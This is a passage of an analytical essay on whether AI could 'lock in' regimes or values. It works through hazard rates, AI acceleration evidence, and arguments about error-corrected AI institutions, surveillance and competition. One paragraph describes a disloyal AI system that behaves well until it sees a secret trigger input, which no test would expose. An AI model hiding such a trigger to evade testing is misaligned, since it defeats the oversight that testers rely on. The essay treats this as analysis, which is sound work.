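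Medical statisticians see this effect in groups of patients who differ in frailty. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* explains that less frail patients live longer, so the average frailty of the survivors falls over time. The group's death rate can then fall even though no individual's has. Similarly, a low collapse rate among old regimes need not mean that any regime became more stable with age, since the fragile ones may already have collapsed. The effect can also reverse comparisons between groups. *Survival Models on Unobserved Heterogeneity and their Applications* cites many reports of populations whose death rates cross at some age, and mentions differences in frailty as an explanation.

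### How closely must the feature stay the same?

A hazard rate is the rate of a particular change, so it depends on how one describes the thing that is supposed to last. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines a "feature" of the world as anything that contributes to the world's value, from a single headache to the existence of civilisation, and a feature's persistence as how long it lasts. This definition applies equally well to a constitution, one of its clauses, or the general outlook behind it, and these can have very different lifespans.

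Suppose a constitution has 100 clauses, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of being changed, independently of the others. The complete text then has a hazard of about 1% a year. It has a 48% chance of lasting 74 years unchanged, and it passes the 90% test only for horizons of up to about ten years. Any single clause passes for horizons of up to about 1,050 years. If the constitution counts as the same as long as at least half of its clauses are unchanged, it passes for horizons of up to about 5,800 years. The hazard of losing more than half the clauses is close to zero for the first few thousand years and then climbs steeply.

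Over any horizon, a coarse feature is at least as likely to last as a more detailed version of it, because anything that ends the coarse feature also ends the detailed version. For example, the end of constitutional government would also end a country's current constitution, whereas an amendment would end only that constitution's exact text.

Under Formation Research's error bounds, the Great Wall of China would still count as the same wall if 0.1% of its parts had moved. Applied to the constitution's 100 clauses, a bound of 0.1% would allow no changes, and the constitution would be locked in for about ten years. With a bound of 50%, it would be locked in for more than 500 times as long. The duration of a lock-in can therefore depend as much on the chosen bound as on what happens in the world. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post on threat models by the person who started Formation Research,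 concedes that the definition is "a bit vague" and that persistent path-dependence might be a more precise term.

MacAskill says the American founders enabled liberal values to persist for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form" by writing them into the Constitution. Described that broadly, the values have already lasted more than three times the 74-year horizon. A more detailed description of what the founders established would include the protection of slavery, which ended in 1865, and the selection of senators by state legislatures, which ended in 1913. Under that description, the founders' arrangement lasted less than a century.

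Almost any lock-in claim becomes true if the feature is described loosely enough, for example as "there are governments". MacAskill recognizes that a definition that is too permissive about what counts as persisting will include cases nobody would call lock-in, while one that is too strict will leave out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. He doesn't say how much detail is right, but his requirement that a lasting effect must predictably change the value of the future offers some guidance. A description of American values that fits both 1790 and the present covers a republic with slavery and one without it, so the persistence of values described that loosely does little to determine how well people's lives go, even if they last for a very long time. The description has to be detailed enough to include whatever made the feature worth worrying about, but each added detail makes it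 less likely that the feature as described will last.

### A number of years, or a share of civilisation's life?

Caplan uses an absolute horizon of a thousand years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use one of "at least millions" of years. MacAskill uses a relative horizon, a "meaningful fraction" of civilisation's life. An arrangement can count as locked in under either kind of horizon but not the other.

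An arrangement with a constant 1 in 20 million chance of ending each year has a 95% chance of lasting a million years, so it passes the 90% test at that horizon. In a civilisation that lasts a trillion years, however, it will on average be in place for only 0.002% of the time, so it fails MacAskill's test.

The opposite can happen if civilisation is short-lived. Suppose civilisation ends after 5,000 years, and an arrangement that begins at the start of that period has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year. On average the arrangement will last for 79% of civilisation's remaining life, but it cannot last a million years. MacAskill might not count this case, because his definition assumes that civilisation lasts "a long time". That assumption reintroduces an absolute horizon into the relative test, without specifying its length.

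How long civilisation could last is very uncertain. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* argues that if our descendants moved to other stars, they could survive at least a thousand times as long as they could by relying on the Sun. Under a relative test, proof that such journeys were possible could cut the highest hazard rate at which an arrangement counts as locked in by a factor of a thousand. Regimes on Earth that had counted as locked in might then no longer qualify. An absolute test avoids this, but it requires choosing a number of years that may turn out to be a trivial part of civilisation's future or longer than the whole of it.

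A regime might also affect how long civilisation lasts. One that chose to stagnate, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, might never leave Earth and would then perish with it. If that happened after a billion years, the regime would have lasted for the rest of civilisation's life, but for only a tenth of one per cent or less of the trillions of years that civilisation might otherwise have had. MacAskill's wording refers to how long civilisation does last, so this counts as a complete lock-in. That seems right, since the regime would have determined the rest of civilisation's history, including when it ended.

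MacAskill's test also differs from the 90% test because it requires a long duration only "in expectation". MacAskill and colleagues likewise treat persistence under uncertainty as expected duration, an average over all possible outcomes. The regime with even odds on the two hazard rates has an expected duration of about 50 million years, but a 50% chance of ending within about 9,300 years. In a civilisation that lasted 100 million years, it would on average be in place for about a third of the time, which is enough to pass MacAskill's test. It has only a 68% chance of lasting a thousand years, so it fails the 90% test at that horizon and every longer one.

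## What does a decade or a century mean if AI speeds up change?

A hazard rate per calendar year is useful only if each year brings roughly the same amount of upheaval. Several writers on lock-in doubt this will stay true. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons, so AGI could do cognitive work much faster than people. Wars and major shifts of power come largely from social processes and technological progress, and faster thinking would speed up both. If such events sped up in proportion, people would live through great turmoil in a single year.

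Karnofsky similarly writes that in a world of digital people, who could run much faster than we do, a lot of "time" could go by before 2100. If they ran a hundred times as fast, the next 74 calendar years would contain 7,400 years of their history, longer than recorded human history.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological development in less than a decade. To illustrate that pace, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Second World War then lasts about seven months, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

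The regime with a hazard of 0.1% a year has a 93% chance of lasting until 2100 at today's pace of change. If the hazard applies to each year's worth of change at that pace, and change becomes ten times faster, 740 years' worth will happen by 2100 and the regime's chance of lasting until then falls to exp(−0.74), or 48%. A claim about "a thousand years" becomes ambiguous in the same way, because a regime that lasted one century at ten times today's pace would go through as much change as Caplan's thousand-year government would at today's pace.

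The same reasoning applies to the onset of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1% per year's worth of change, the probability of this happening by 2100 is 7% at today's pace and 52% at ten times that pace. Faster change would therefore bring down more of the fragile regimes this century and give the world more chances to enter a durable one.

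### Which causes of collapse would speed up?

Some things that can end a regime would not speed up with technology. Asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions would not become more frequent, and a human ruler would age at the same rate unless medicine stopped ageing. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that human thought and learning are hard to accelerate, and that many institutions run on rigid schedules. In their second thought experiment, technology changes as much as it really did in the century from 1925, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

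This unevenness makes the tenfold calculation uncertain in both directions. Some causes of collapse would stay at their old yearly rate. But rulers with less time to understand each new development would make more mistakes, so other causes might speed up more than the technology did. Popular revolt might belong to either group, since its organisers are also human and would have as little time as the government. The table shows how much the assumptions matter for a regime whose hazard is 0.1% a year at today's pace.

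| Assumption | Equivalent years at today's pace, 2026 to 2100 | Chance of lasting until 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard follows the calendar | 74 | 93% |
| Twice today's pace throughout | 148 | 86% |
| One decade at ten times the pace, then today's pace | 164 | 85% |
| Ten times the pace, but only half the hazard speeds up | 407 | 67% |
| Ten times the pace, and all the hazard speeds up | 740 | 48% |

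The third row is closest to a literal reading of "a century in a decade". A single compressed decade does far less damage than a permanently faster world, so anyone who uses the argument needs to say how long the acceleration lasts.

Rapid change might not last, because inventions could run out. Writers on the long-term future use "technological maturity" for the point when a civilisation has made all the major inventions it ever will. After that, new technology can no longer upset an existing order. MacAskill expects the disruption to ease off earlier, as fewer discoveries remain. Fast progress would make it ease off sooner.

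Suppose that maturity is 1,000 years away at today's pace, and that all of the regime's hazard comes from new technology. A regime founded now has a 37% chance of surviving until maturity, however fast the change comes. At ten times today's pace, maturity arrives in 100 years, so a regime that survives is safe from technology 900 years sooner.

A regime founded later does benefit from faster progress. If it begins in 2100 after 74 years of tenfold progress, only 260 years' worth of change at today's pace remain, and it has a 77% chance of reaching maturity. If progress has stayed at today's pace, 926 years' worth remain, and the chance is 40%. When change is fast, a regime founded near the end of the rapid change would therefore be a much better candidate for lock-in than one founded at the beginning. However, the distance to maturity is a guess, and a regime could still collapse from other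 causes after reaching it.

### How well supported is the speed-up?

The forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade is an extrapolation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once the AI total rivals the human total, total research effort will grow far faster, and technology will advance faster too. Today, researchers can measure an early step in that process by testing whether AI is speeding up the development of AI.

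AI companies report heavy use of their own systems. Anthropic says that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. These figures measure how much the companies rely on AI, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

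Anthropic's safety policy contains a more relevant test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company looks for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and for signs that AI is plausibly the cause. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold. Its August risk report took the same view, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (The initials stand for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI.)

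A newer assessment, published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, puts that judgement in doubt. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

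Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The evidence seems too close to the threshold to settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in its baseline period, whereas Anthropic's policy calls for comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

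Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was cautious in a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

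A doubling might also be all there is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1. The term e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point, and c is how much capability rises as algorithms become more efficient, about 6.5 on their scale. The condition therefore holds if e exceeds about 0.15. At that level, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, which improves the algorithms enough to yield roughly one more point, and the process sustains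 itself.

To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would amount to about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

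This result is compatible with METR's later finding, because feedback below the threshold can still make progress faster while companies keep adding staff and computers. The 9% figure also doesn't show whether feedback is still below the threshold. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would be about 15.5% per point, just above the threshold. But their newest model was presumably more than 16 points ahead, which would lower the figure, and employees' impressions are weak evidence.

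For lock-in, the larger gap is between improving AI models and speeding up the events that bring down governments. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as those needed to optimise AI systems, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy, and they think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate first. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The present evidence supports roughly a doubling in one company's progress on measurable tasks, while the tenfold case still depends on a forecast. Even if that doubling spread to every cause of political collapse and lasted until 2100, the example regime's chance of surviving would fall only from 93% to 86%.

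### Lock-in escape velocity

Rapid change would also give rulers new ways to protect themselves and a reason to use them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that leaders who wanted only to stay safe and in power for their natural lifetimes might have to make society much more stable than it otherwise would be. MacAskill adds that surveillance introduced to guard against new weapons would also help its owners secure their power. If change came ten times faster than today, a government would have to survive a century's worth of upheaval to last a decade, but it could use the inventions made in that time to help it do so.

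MacAskill's argument about "lock-in escape velocity", in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, depends on a government using each secure period in this way to obtain a longer one. If the periods start at ten years and double, the government has ruled for 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years after n stages. If each stage succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the government's chance of completing all n stages is pⁿ. In the earlier example, p was 95%, and it took 17 stages to reach a million years and 37 to reach a trillion. The table extends this example to other values of p.

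| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of passing a million years | Chance of passing a trillion years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 2% | 0 |
| 95% | 42% | 15% | 0 |
| 99% | 84% | 69% | 0 |
| 95% at first, with the chance of failure halving at each stage | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first three rows don't strictly show an escape, because a government that runs the same risk at every stage will eventually fail, though the doubling makes the wait extremely long. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it must reduce the risk per stage fast enough for all the later risks to add up to a finite total, as in the last row. MacAskill says only that each extension is "very likely", which is consistent with any of the last three rows. Raising the chance of each extension from 95% to 99% raises the chance of passing a trillion years from about one in seven to more than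 two in three.

Even a constant 95% chance of surviving each stage is demanding, because the stages grow longer. The 17th stage lasts about 655,000 years, and surviving it with 95% probability requires an annual risk of failure of about 1 in 13 million. Success in the early stages would be weak evidence that a government could keep its risk that low.

MacAskill supports the premise about motive with a list of rulers who tried to crush their rivals. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. The list is good evidence that rulers try to entrench their values, but Mary's attempt barely outlasted her reign. Any argument that such attempts are likely to succeed has to rest on the new technology, because the history suggests they usually fail.

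The argument also depends on the doublings continuing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a government that already has international enforcement and vets its AI systems could perhaps become several orders of magnitude more stable with few extra resources. They allow that other factors might instead make each further gain harder. Suppose the periods stop growing after the seventh stage, when the government has ruled for 1,270 years and can secure its rule for 640 years at a time. It would then need more than 1,500 further successes to reach a million years. Even with a 99% chance of success at each stage, its chance of lasting that long from the start would be about one in seven million.

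## How far into the future can a lock-in claim be supported?

In 1787 John Adams wrote that the institutions then being made in America "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Assadi quotes the remark as prophetic in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Some of those institutions survive, but the 239 years since then are too few to confirm a prediction about at least 2,000.

Most political arrangements fail much sooner. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the typical life of a national constitution since 1789 at about 19 years. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999) found that military governments after 1945 lasted about nine years on average and single-party regimes about 23. Ancient empires lasted longer, averaging about 220 years across the 41 examined in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman,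 2011). Their lifespans roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an old empire was about as likely to fall in the next year as a young one.

The table treats each figure as an average life under a constant hazard. The last two columns show how many times lower the hazard would have to be to give a 90% chance of lasting through the horizon.

| Arrangement | Typical life | Yearly hazard | Reduction needed for 1,000 years | Reduction needed for 1 million years |
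|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military government | 9 years | 11% | 1,050 times | 1,050,000 times |
| National constitution | 19 years | 5% | 500 times | 500,000 times |
| Single-party regime | 23 years | 4% | 410 times | 410,000 times |
| Ancient empire | 220 years | 0.5% | 43 times | 43,000 times |

A few institutions have lasted far longer. The papacy and the Japanese monarchy are both well over a thousand years old, but they are rare survivors among a very large number of institutions, and what they do has changed greatly. AI might remove the causes of past instability, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, but the table shows how much it would have to achieve.

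Forecasters have no track record over these time spans either. Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Tetlock and colleagues examined easier questions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Slow-moving subjects like these are the closest match to a lock-in claim, but the forecasts covered periods of only up to 25 years.

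In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that he could check. Many were too vague to score and few came with probabilities, so he could learn little about how accurate such forecasts tend to be.

### How much observation would be enough?

Suppose that AI-run governments exist and none has failed yet. Let N be the total number of years they have run, so ten governments that have each run for a century give N = 1,000. If each has the same constant hazard h, the chance of seeing no failures is exp(−hN), which drops below 5% once h exceeds about 3/N. Seeing no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the hazard is no higher than about 3/N.

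A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly hazard of at most 1.05 × 10⁻⁷. Setting 3/N equal to that gives an N of about 28 million failure-free years. At any horizon, supporting a 90% chance requires a failure-free record about 28 times as long. Observers would have to watch 200 independent governments for 142,000 years without a single collapse to support the million-year claim.

Recorded history is far too short to support claims of very long lock-in. If 200 states had existed at all times over the past 5,000 years, they would provide a million institution-years of data. Even if none of them had ever fallen, that record would support a 90% chance of survival for only about 35,000 years. A single world government is even harder to assess, because there are no others to pool data from. If one took power today and lasted until 2100, its record still wouldn't support a 90% chance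 of surviving another three years.

Prior beliefs about the hazard can reduce the requirement, but not by much. Under the exponential distribution of hazard rates used earlier, a regime that has already lasted about nine times as long as the horizon has a 90% chance of lasting through it. For a million-year horizon, the regime would still need to have lasted about nine million years.

The parts of an institution, such as its AI systems, are easier to observe than the whole. A government could collect 28 million copy-years of observations by running a million copies of an AI system for 28 years, or for less than four months at a hundred times normal speed. Nobody can do this with a dynasty or a constitution, so an argument from engineering might support claims about a longer period than an argument from history.

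However, the result holds only for situations like those in the test. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman from Forethought, acknowledges that testers cannot produce every input. For example, factoring the product of two very large primes is extremely hard, but checking a proposed answer is quick. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw the correct factors, and no test would expose it. The paper suggests supervising the system closely whenever an unprecedented input appears and inspecting its internal computations for signs of a hidden plan.

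### What simulations can add

Google DeepMind researchers have simulated lock-in over much shorter periods. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's record of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. Each is a list of numbers. For one person and one assistant, without random noise, the equations are

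dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the person towards the recorded values with strength α, while experience pulls the person towards E at rate w. The assistant updates its record at rate λ.

If conditions drift steadily, the person's values end up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind them. With the default settings, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. It falls to 20 if the assistant exerts no pull (α = 0) and rises to 120 if α = 0.5.

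In these equations, values keep changing as fast as conditions do, but with a delay, although Tomašev and colleagues call this a risk of value lock-in. The person also eventually recovers from a single sudden change. At the default settings, the remaining gap shrinks by about 63% every 46 steps. With α at 0.5, the same reduction takes about 128 steps. In one simulation, a population with α at 0.5 appeared trapped after a shock, but the run ended only 120 steps after the shock.

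In an extended version, institutions follow public opinion, so slower change in people's values also slows change in their conditions. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, conditions change at a third of the speed that outside forces alone would produce, compared with half without the assistants' pull. Here too, the assistants delay change but don't stop it. The model also assumes that change is for the better, but the paper notes that attachment to older values might protect people if, for example, support for human rights were eroding.

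The steps have no fixed length, but the paper limits how long they can be. Nobody in the simulated population is born or dies, so Tomašev and colleagues consider the model reasonable only within a generation. A default run has 10,000 steps, which would take 27 years if each step were a day and 192 years if each were a week. The model therefore bears on claims about years or a few decades. It leaves out the people who would enter the population over longer periods, whose assistants would have no record of old values.

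### Preserving what the founders wanted

Any claim about thousands or millions of years has to rest on a theoretical argument, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest one. It begins with a stored mind that, like the AGI in MacAskill's example, preserves the founders' judgement as well as their words. This mind might be a digital emulation of a founder's brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases. People could ask it how the founders would judge a new moral problem, whereas nobody can now establish what the Bible's writers would have thought about one created by modern technology.

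The next problem is keeping the record intact. If damage affects each copy independently, the chance that it alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Error-correcting codes are more efficient because, for long messages, they can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while increasing storage by only a constant factor. These methods require digital data, but almost all AI systems already use it, and digital computers can simulate analogue ones to any desired precision.

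Voting protects computations in a similar way. Suppose that each copy of an AI judge gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time. Three copies return a wrong majority only if at least two of them err, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies the figure is about 0.001%. The table shows what this means for a government that asks its judges one question a year and collapses if the majority is ever wrong. The last column assumes that one error in every thousand comes from a flaw that all the copies share.

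| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, if errors are independent | Longest horizon with a 90% chance of survival | The same, if one error in 1,000 is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 350 years | 340 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10,700 years | 5,300 years |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 8.7 million years | 10,500 years |
| 17 | 1 in 44 trillion | 4.7 trillion years | 10,500 years |

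Extending the horizon from millions of years to trillions takes only eight more copies if errors are independent. But if even one error in a thousand is shared, the government can't last much longer than 10,000 years, no matter how many copies there are.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults occur independently of one another, but they accept that this assumption fails for larger disturbances. A meteorite that hits a computer, for example, damages everything stored there at once. To guard against this, they propose keeping backups in many distant places.

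Distance between copies does not protect against a reasoning mistake that every copy would make. The paper proposes having AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on important decisions, but it claims only that this would eliminate effectively random drift. Systems built to the same design might all accept the same bad argument. The paper does not estimate how often that would happen, and the table suggests that even a very small rate would matter.

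### Can an AI system learn without changing its aims?

An institution has to build AI systems that share its goals before it can worry about those systems drifting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban rivals, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. The founders might also accept systems whose values differed slightly from theirs if the alternative were to hand power to successive generations of people with their own values.

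Error correction ensures that an AI system's program runs as written, but it does not prevent changes that result from the program running correctly. To act competently, the system has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its values are tied to those rules, as human values seem to be, learning could alter its values too. Its goals also depend on concepts whose meaning might shift. For example, a system told to preserve democracy would have to decide what counts as a voter in a world of digital minds.

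The main proposed remedy is to limit how much any powerful system learns between checks. The institution could often reset most systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original judge and give each a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. Verdicts that depended on the order would indicate a problem. Systems that had learned a great deal could work under supervisors that had learned less and could veto dangerous actions.

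These measures become harder to apply as the world changes. A judge restored after a million years might need to learn a vast amount before it could understand the question, and it might drift as it learned. The authors reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, forbid philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress. Given these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid, though they say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source.

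This defence becomes more reliable as an institution gives up more learning. It therefore works best for a society that stagnates, and less well for one that has to keep developing technology to survive.

### Staying in control

The last part of the argument assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Its own AI systems would produce its energy, run its administration and command its forces, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. An opponent would instead have to take some harmful action, which the institution could watch for.

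The paper estimates the cost of surveillance from 2022 prices, when eight of Nvidia's A100 chips could be rented for about $10 an hour. By its estimate, this much computing power probably equals or exceeds that of a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. However, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. A decade of such progress would reduce the annual cost to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion. Less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space.

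Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity. A world with centralised power might be vulnerable to a single attack on its computers that a more divided world would survive. The problem of shared errors applies here too, since copies kept on different continents may all run software with the same flaw.

The argument is much weaker without dominance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation. The government rearmed after a stronger outsider, the United States, sent a fleet in 1853.

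### What if competition never ends?

The economist Robin Hanson raised the objection about competition that Karnofsky was answering. Karnofsky agrees that better technology does not obviously remove competition as a source of change. In reply, he describes ways competition could end, such as a division of the galaxy, but does not show that it will.

Assadi extends the objection from competition by describing an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and the larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Assadi says a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders could prevent a similar outcome. Without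 any of these, an evolutionary future is hard to avoid.

This gives a way to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, strong coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is 12.5%, so if competition inevitably prevails without them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. A lock-in claim has a stricter requirement, because the protection has to last for the whole horizon. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years and then break up into competing states. If the Earth stayed habitable for another billion years, that government would have ruled for 0.1% of that time.

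Coordination might become easier if AI systems could inspect one another's code, or if rival states built machines together to enforce their treaties. Assadi is cautious about both ideas and cites a 2015 programming contest to show why. Entrants wrote software to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead, for use in a fictional disarmament treaty. The winning program's code looked harmless, but it let a country pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead and claim credit for dismantling it.

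Competition may also matter more over long horizons than recent history suggests. According to Assadi, technology has lately changed too fast for competition to weed out the least advantageous practices at any one stage. If technological progress slowed or stopped, competition would have time to do so. Technological maturity would therefore protect a regime from disruptive inventions but expose it to slower pressures from its rivals.

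Those pressures might settle on one set of practices that stays dominant indefinitely. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes value lock-in as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. A competitive world like the one Karnofsky describes could reach that point without anyone planning it. Competition is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a chosen regime will last for millions of years, but a weaker objection to the claim that some set of values or practices will last that long.

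### What if everyone would come to agree?

Moral reflection might also undo a lock-in. If there are moral facts that careful inquiry can discover, societies that begin with different values might end up with the same ones, much as they would presumably arrive at the same physics. Assadi adds that even without such facts, people's values could converge after enough reflection. Some moral disputes might also rest on disagreements about how economies and societies work, which better evidence could resolve.

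Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI could make many different sets of values last. They accept that part of this claim would fail if every institution that pursued philosophy seriously ended up with similar values. The claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue philosophy seriously, which they hope would be rare.

If everyone eventually converged on the same values, those values might still last as long as civilisation. But earlier choices would have made little difference to them, so they would lack the contingency that MacAskill requires for persistent path-dependence. A dictator who banned moral philosophy could still preserve other values, at least for as long as the ban held.

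### Millions, billions and trillions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that a civilisation could preserve information and prevent disruption, but less sure that it could build loyal AI systems and keep them loyal. They are especially confident that a civilisation could be made stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. It would not need new technology or ideas, and without them its AI systems would have little reason to change.

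The million-year claim also requires a society to survive natural disasters. Ord estimates the risk from these at about one in a million a year, which implies a 90% chance of surviving for only about 105,000 years. A machine society would have to be almost ten times as resistant as ours to have the same chance of surviving a million years. That seems plausible, since machines do not catch biological diseases and could store energy for years without sunlight.

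Observation also helps with asteroids. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, and it did its global damage mainly through the atmosphere. The absence of a worse impact in that time supports a 90% chance of avoiding one for about 3.5 million years. Few other hazards have a record long enough to directly support a claim about millions of years.

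The paper cites predictions that complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and that the Sun will consume the planet in seven or eight billion. A machine society might outlast complex life, but it would eventually have to leave Earth or do engineering in space on an enormous scale.

The paper finds no conflict between space travel and lock-in. A civilisation that only wanted to survive could occupy a few neighbouring solar systems, with messages taking a few years to pass between them. If it spread across galaxies, each expedition could carry the same values and a preset method for resolving differences. But the risk of defection grows with the number of settlements. If one breakaway settlement could threaten the rest, a civilisation with a million settlements would need each to be a million times less likely to defect than a lone settlement, to keep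 the overall risk the same.

Alien civilisations are, according to the paper, the outside force most likely to end an otherwise stable arrangement. The best models it cites suggest that we will probably not see one for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. The danger might also pass, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would face no more outside interference.

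Unknown physics is harder to assess. Standard cosmology predicts no event that would suddenly disrupt the whole universe, but people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. The universe has existed for about 13 billion years. Under the earlier rule, that would support a 90% chance of avoiding such an event for only about 460 million more years. Even that estimate is generous, because nobody would be here to notice if such an event had destroyed the conditions for life.

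The paper gives better-than-even odds that stability for a trillion years is feasible without aliens. It also gives a more cautious estimate, a probability of at least 20% that stability over billions or trillions of years is feasible, which it describes as fairly robustly supported by its arguments. Both estimates concern feasibility, so the chance that such a society will exist is lower.

A society that had solved all these problems would eventually run short of energy. Astronomers expect stars to stop forming between one trillion and a hundred trillion years from now. This would not end a lock-in immediately, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years and a society could store fuel to use after they had gone out. But once stars stopped forming, the society would have a fixed supply of fuel, and how long it survived would depend on how quickly it used that fuel.

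## How does discounting limit the horizon that matters?

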